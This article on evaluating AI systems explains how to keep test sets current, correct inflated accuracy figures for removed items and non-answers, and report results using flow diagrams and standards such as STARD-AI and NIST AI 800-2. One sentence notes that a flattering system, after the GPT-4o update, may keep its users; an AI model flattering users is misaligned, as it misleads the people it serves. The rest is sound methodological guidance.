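Test sets go out of date as users, products and correct answers change. But if an evaluator replaces all the items at once, a change in the score could come from either the system or the test. Keeping some items fixed and updating the others separately avoids this.

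| Part of the test set | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A past random sample of production | Comparing versions over time |
| Renewed | The latest random sample of production | Estimating current production accuracy |
| Failures | Complaints, incidents and targeted searches | Checking that known faults stay fixed |

When the renewed part of the test set changes, the evaluator should run the same system on the old and new items. If it scores 88% on the old ones and 83% on the new ones, the new items are about 5 points harder. A later version that scores 86% on the new items has probably improved by 3 points, even though the published score fell from 88% to 86%. If a refund rule changes, the evaluator also has to correct the affected answers in the fixed part and regrade earlier versions' replies. Developers shouldn't see the fixed items, or they may tune the system to them.

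Adding only reported failures makes the test set steadily less representative. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 random items right, and the evaluator adds 250 production cases that the system got wrong. The score falls from 90% to 72%, although the system has not changed. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so some of the added cases may pass on the next run. If 40% of them do, the score rises to 80%, again without any change to the system. Someone who saw only these scores would think the system had deteriorated and then partly recovered.

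Reported failures are still useful for catching faults that return. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and later moving tasks an agent passes reliably into a regression suite, where nearly everything should pass. OpenAI likewise reports results on difficult prompts separately from results on representative ones.

*AI Evals* suggests reviewing at least 100 new records in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks. It also suggests running checks less often, or retiring them, if the system always passes. This saves money in the failures part, but the two random parts should keep their easy items. The guide also recommends following product measures such as active users over longer periods, because changes to the test set don't affect them. After the GPT-4o update, it would be unwise to rely on these measures alone, since a flattering system may keep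 its users.

For each run, GitHub records the prompt, model and dataset versions and the system's configuration. It changes only one major element at a time so the team can tell what caused any change in score.

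## Reporting a score and judging one reported by others

A company draws 1,000 customer messages at random to test an AI system for its help desk. Reviewers remove 150 of them as ambiguous and run the system on the other 850. The system gives no answer to 100 of those and answers 690 of the remaining 750 correctly. The company announces 92% accuracy, a figure that covers only three quarters of the original sample. The table shows the correction one step at a time.

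| Step | Calculation | Accuracy | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced score | 690/750 | 92.0% | |
| Count the 100 messages without an answer | 690/850 | 81.2% | Disclosure only |
| Restore the 150 ambiguous messages, 60 of which the system gets right | (690 + 60)/1,000 | 75.0% | New data: replies to the 150 messages, and grades for them |
| Give ambiguous messages their true share of production, 30% instead of 15% | 0.7 × 690/850 + 0.3 × 60/150 | 68.8% | New data: a recent sample of messages, sorted into clear and ambiguous |

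Counting the non-answers lowers the score by 10.8 points, more than either of the other corrections, and the company already has the numbers needed for this correction. If it publishes them but never tests the system on the 150 removed messages, readers can tell only that accuracy on all 1,000 messages is between 69% (690/1,000) and 84% (840/1,000).

Running the removed messages is easy, but the company needs a rule for grading them because the reviewers removed them for having no obvious answer. It could accept any reply that most reviewers find reasonable, including a question that would clarify what the customer meant. A stricter rule would give a lower score than 60 out of 150.

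Ambiguous messages might have become more common because the help desk now serves new customers who don't know the product names. This is easy to check. Reading 400 recent messages, drawn at random, would establish the 30% figure to within 4.5 points, leaving less than 2 points of uncertainty in the final score. The calculation still assumes the system does as well on each kind of message as it did in the test.

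A confidence interval would not have revealed any of these problems. For 690 correct answers out of 750, the 95% interval runs from about 90% to 94%, far above all three corrected figures. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation, but such intervals don't account for cases left out of the count.

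### The minimum report

Medical researchers use a flow diagram to show where cases went. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a standard for research on root-canal problems, asks for a chart that runs from the first check of eligibility to the final results. It should include the number of unclear results, missing data and departures from the plan. For the help desk, with some invented detail, the chart could look like this:

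```
All text messages to the help desk, January-December 2025      212,000
└─ drawn at random                                               1,000
   ├─ removed as ambiguous before the main run                     150
   │     run separately: 60 correct, 65 wrong, 25 no answer
   └─ kept for the main run                                        850
      ├─ no answer                                                 100
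      │     55 abstentions, 15 refusals, 20 timeouts, 10 unreadable
      └─ answered                                                  750
            690 correct, 60 wrong
```

The chart gives the source and date of the inputs, the results for the removed items, and the counts of correct, wrong and unanswered cases. The reasons for removal and the scoring rule fit in a short paragraph below it:

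> Three reviewers, who had not seen any of the system's replies, removed a message if at least two of them saw more than one reasonable reading. A reply counts as correct if two support staff would have sent it unchanged. The system had 60 seconds per message. The evaluators reran connection failures up to three times, and every other case without an answer scores zero.

Readers can calculate the rates they need from this. The system answers 87.5% of all 1,000 messages, gets 85.7% of those answers right, and sends a wrong answer to 12.5% of customers.

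Results for each item are worth reporting if the evaluator can release them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two AI agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail the same tasks on every run, so a company can give those tasks to people. Another may fail different tasks each time, so the company can't predict which tasks to reassign. The researchers ran each task five times to tell the two apart, and they want evaluators to report how much each task's result varies between runs.

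### Questions to ask about someone else's score

| Question | Sign of a problem | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs is the score meant to cover, and when did they originate? | A benchmark's name with no description or date | Look up the original dataset and compare it with the intended use |
| How many items were there before any removals? | An odd number of items, such as 477 from a set of 500; "a curated subset" | Count the missing items as all wrong, then as all right |
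| Who removed items, and had they seen results? | Reviewers checked only the failures | Look for a removal log, and prefer the score on the full set |
| How many cases got an answer? | A percentage without a denominator; "valid responses only"; "excluding errors" | Multiply by coverage if it appears anywhere, or ask for it |
| How does the score treat a non-answer? | A low hallucination rate with no accuracy beside it | Look for the numbers of correct, wrong and unanswered cases |
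| Does the mix of inputs resemble mine? | One average with no breakdown | Reweight the breakdown if there is one; otherwise test a sample of one's own inputs |
| Did every system face the same test? | A footnote beside one model only; different tools, limits or numbers of attempts | Compare only the results with matching conditions |

When a test set has an unusual number of items, it is usually because someone removed or lost cases for a reason they could explain in a sentence. The reader should look for that explanation, but the unusual number is not proof of bad faith.

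Arithmetic can sometimes expose a wrong denominator. If a system attempts each of 500 tasks once and each attempt either passes or fails, its score must be a multiple of 0.2%. A score of 59.9% would mean that it passed 299.5 tasks, so the evaluator must have used a different number of tasks, averaged several runs or made a mistake. The check works only for small tests, because with 1,000 or more tasks every score to one decimal place is possible.

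### The questions applied to Epoch AI's SWE-bench page

Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, updated in 2026, answers most of these questions. It gives the number of coding tasks Epoch omits (16 of 500), typical reasons for omitting them, and the largest effect the omission could have on a score. It also notes that Epoch amended the tests for one of the remaining 484 tasks.

Its rule for long runs avoids a common kind of missing case. A model may use up to 2 million tokens of new text and reread up to 20 million stored tokens. Once it exceeds either limit, it must submit whatever code it has written, so the run still produces something to grade. Epoch AI reports that models reach the limits only in abnormal cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

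The change log is just as useful. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software that runs the models, along with the test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models and now leaves older results out of the default chart. Without the log, a reader comparing one model's January score with another's March score could have thought the second model was better when the upgrade had raised its score.

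Epoch AI names the source of the tasks but not the dates of the issues, which would help readers judge how likely a model is to have seen the fixes in training. It describes typical faults without matching them to the 16 omitted tasks, and its method description gives no rule for refusals or failed calls to a model. It also cites its earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks have errors, although OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in at least 16%. A "Flawed" label beside the benchmark's name does warn readers not to rely on the benchmark too heavily.

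The arithmetic check reveals a small error. To show that the omission hardly matters, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard as 59.9% with all 500 tasks and 59.8% without the 16. With one attempt per task, neither figure is possible. But 299 out of 500 is 59.8% and 290 out of 484 is 59.9%, so Epoch AI probably swapped the two scores. If so, leaving out the tasks raises the score by 0.1 points instead of lowering it, which doesn't affect Epoch AI's argument. Readers can detect the error only because Epoch AI published both denominators.

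### What formal guidance requires

The most detailed rules come from medicine. STARD 2015, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, includes an item on how researchers handled indeterminate (inconclusive) results. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* says that studies have reported such results in up to 40% of cases, and encourages authors to always report how often they occurred and why. Its example of good practice is a study of appendicitis in which the researchers counted every indeterminate result as an error.

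*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extended the STARD checklist to AI with 18 new or modified items. Over 240 people took part in the process. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers nearly everything in the minimum report.

| Part of the minimum report | What STARD-AI asks for | Item |
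|---|---|---|
| Reasons for removal | Exclusion criteria for patients and for data, in the order of use | 7 |
| Source and date of the inputs | Setting, location, dates and origin of the data | 9, 11 |
| Treatment of non-answers | How the authors handled indeterminate results and missing data | 19, 20 |
| Flow diagram | A diagram of the flow of participants | 24 |
| Resemblance to production | Whether the target condition is distributed as in the intended population | 28 |
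| Counts of right and wrong results | A table of test results against correct answers | 30 |

The checklist has no item for results on excluded cases. It requires authors to state how they handled missing results but doesn't prescribe a method, so a study can drop them all and still comply by saying so. This disclosure is still useful, because a reader who knows about the omission can correct for it.

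Guidance on language models is newer and less specific. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft's section on results covers statistical uncertainty, data sharing and careful wording of claims. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as averages, and treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. In early December 2026, NIST's list of updates showed newer drafts but no final version of this one.

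The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says an average is not enough on its own. It wants evaluators to keep complete logs, including those of any AI grader, and to record the model version, provider and settings. It also wants them to read transcripts for refusals and formatting errors, and to state whether the model's safeguards were on. It does not say how to count refusals, and it treats the interpretation of results as out of scope. ISED Canada adds that evaluators should disclose any relationship with the developer.

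An evaluator could follow all three documents and still publish the help desk's 92%, as long as the method section mentioned the exclusions somewhere. The flow diagram is the most useful part of the medical rules to borrow, because it puts the losses next to the score.

### How well authors comply

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length, which can affect coverage, was missing from 95.6%.

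In 180 cases where a model's developer and an outside party had both tested it on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Readers can seldom compare two sources, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

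These figures probably make reporting look worse than it is. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion, so a setting that a developer disclosed only in a long technical report could count as missing. The study's estimate that the median benchmark has 10.7% of the recommended documentation, or three of 28 fields, has a similar weakness. Many of the other fields come from automatically generated description cards, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had, so the median benchmark probably has no card, even if its creators documented those details in their paper. The study also didn't measure how often evaluators disclose removed items or non-answers.

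Medicine has better evidence on those. Besides the finding that 35% of diagnostic studies adequately reported missing or inconclusive results, *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis* found a similar gap when it checked 25 studies against a version of STARD. The studies met 81.4% of the requirements overall, but only three included a flow diagram, the one item that shows which cases went missing. A high compliance score can therefore hide that omission.

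Journals can improve reporting by making a standard compulsory. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compares 39 articles that *Radiology* published in 2015 with 27 from 2019, after it began requiring STARD. The share that stated whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series rose from 56% to 93%. The share that gave the place and dates of recruitment rose only from 56% to 63%, which could easily be due to chance with so few articles.

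*Reporting of flow diagrams in randomised controlled trials* looked at dental trials, which have a similar guideline called CONSORT. In journals that endorse it, 71% of articles had a flow diagram, compared with 40% in other journals. Endorsement may not fully explain the difference, since those journals may also attract more careful authors. Only 56% of the diagrams were complete, and 30% omitted the reasons patients dropped out, so readers couldn't judge whether the dropouts were likely to bias the result.

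### Cost, confusion and the choice of one figure

The minimum report is much shorter than a long reporting form, and most of its numbers come straight from the logs. The only substantial extra work is running and grading the removed items. In the help-desk example, that adds 150 cases to 850, but a random 50 of the 150 would be enough to estimate accuracy on all 1,000 messages to within about 2 points. Evaluators object that full reporting takes too much work, and this is true of long forms. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have not widely adopted those forms, partly because they duplicate what other documents already contain.

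ISED Canada advises evaluators to withhold dangerous content, methods for bypassing safeguards, and a large part of any test set that could leak into training data. Evaluators can follow this advice and still publish a flow diagram, because it contains only counts and reasons.

The worry about confusing readers is fair, because a manager with five minutes won't study seven percentages. Reuel and colleagues present the same record as a plain-language summary by default, with the technical detail available to those who want it. If the prompt settings are missing, the summary includes a sentence stating that nobody documented how the model was prompted. The 12 people they interviewed were generally positive, and one called the time saved "huge", but whether readers draw better conclusions still needs a proper test.

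Developers also have a commercial reason to disclose less. A company that announces 75% while its competitor announces 92% looks worse, even if the competitor left out a quarter of its cases. The company can allow a fair comparison by also publishing its own 92%, labelled "accuracy on the 750 clear messages it answered". Buyers can press both companies for the same counts.

A report with room for only one figure should give all-item accuracy on the original random sample, with removed items restored and non-answers counted as zero. For the help desk, that is "correct on 750 of 1,000 randomly chosen messages", which also states the denominator. The company can't raise this figure by deleting hard messages or letting the system decline them. If the company has measured the 30% share of ambiguous messages, it should lead with 68.8% instead, labelled as an estimate for current traffic, but 75.0%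 is the better choice if the 30% is a guess.

Guessing can raise all-item accuracy, so the first number to add is the share of messages that got a wrong answer, 12.5% here. Where a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer, as in medicine, the report should instead lead with a threshold score that reflects this difference. It should then also give the score of a system that never answers, because few readers could otherwise tell whether 80% is good.
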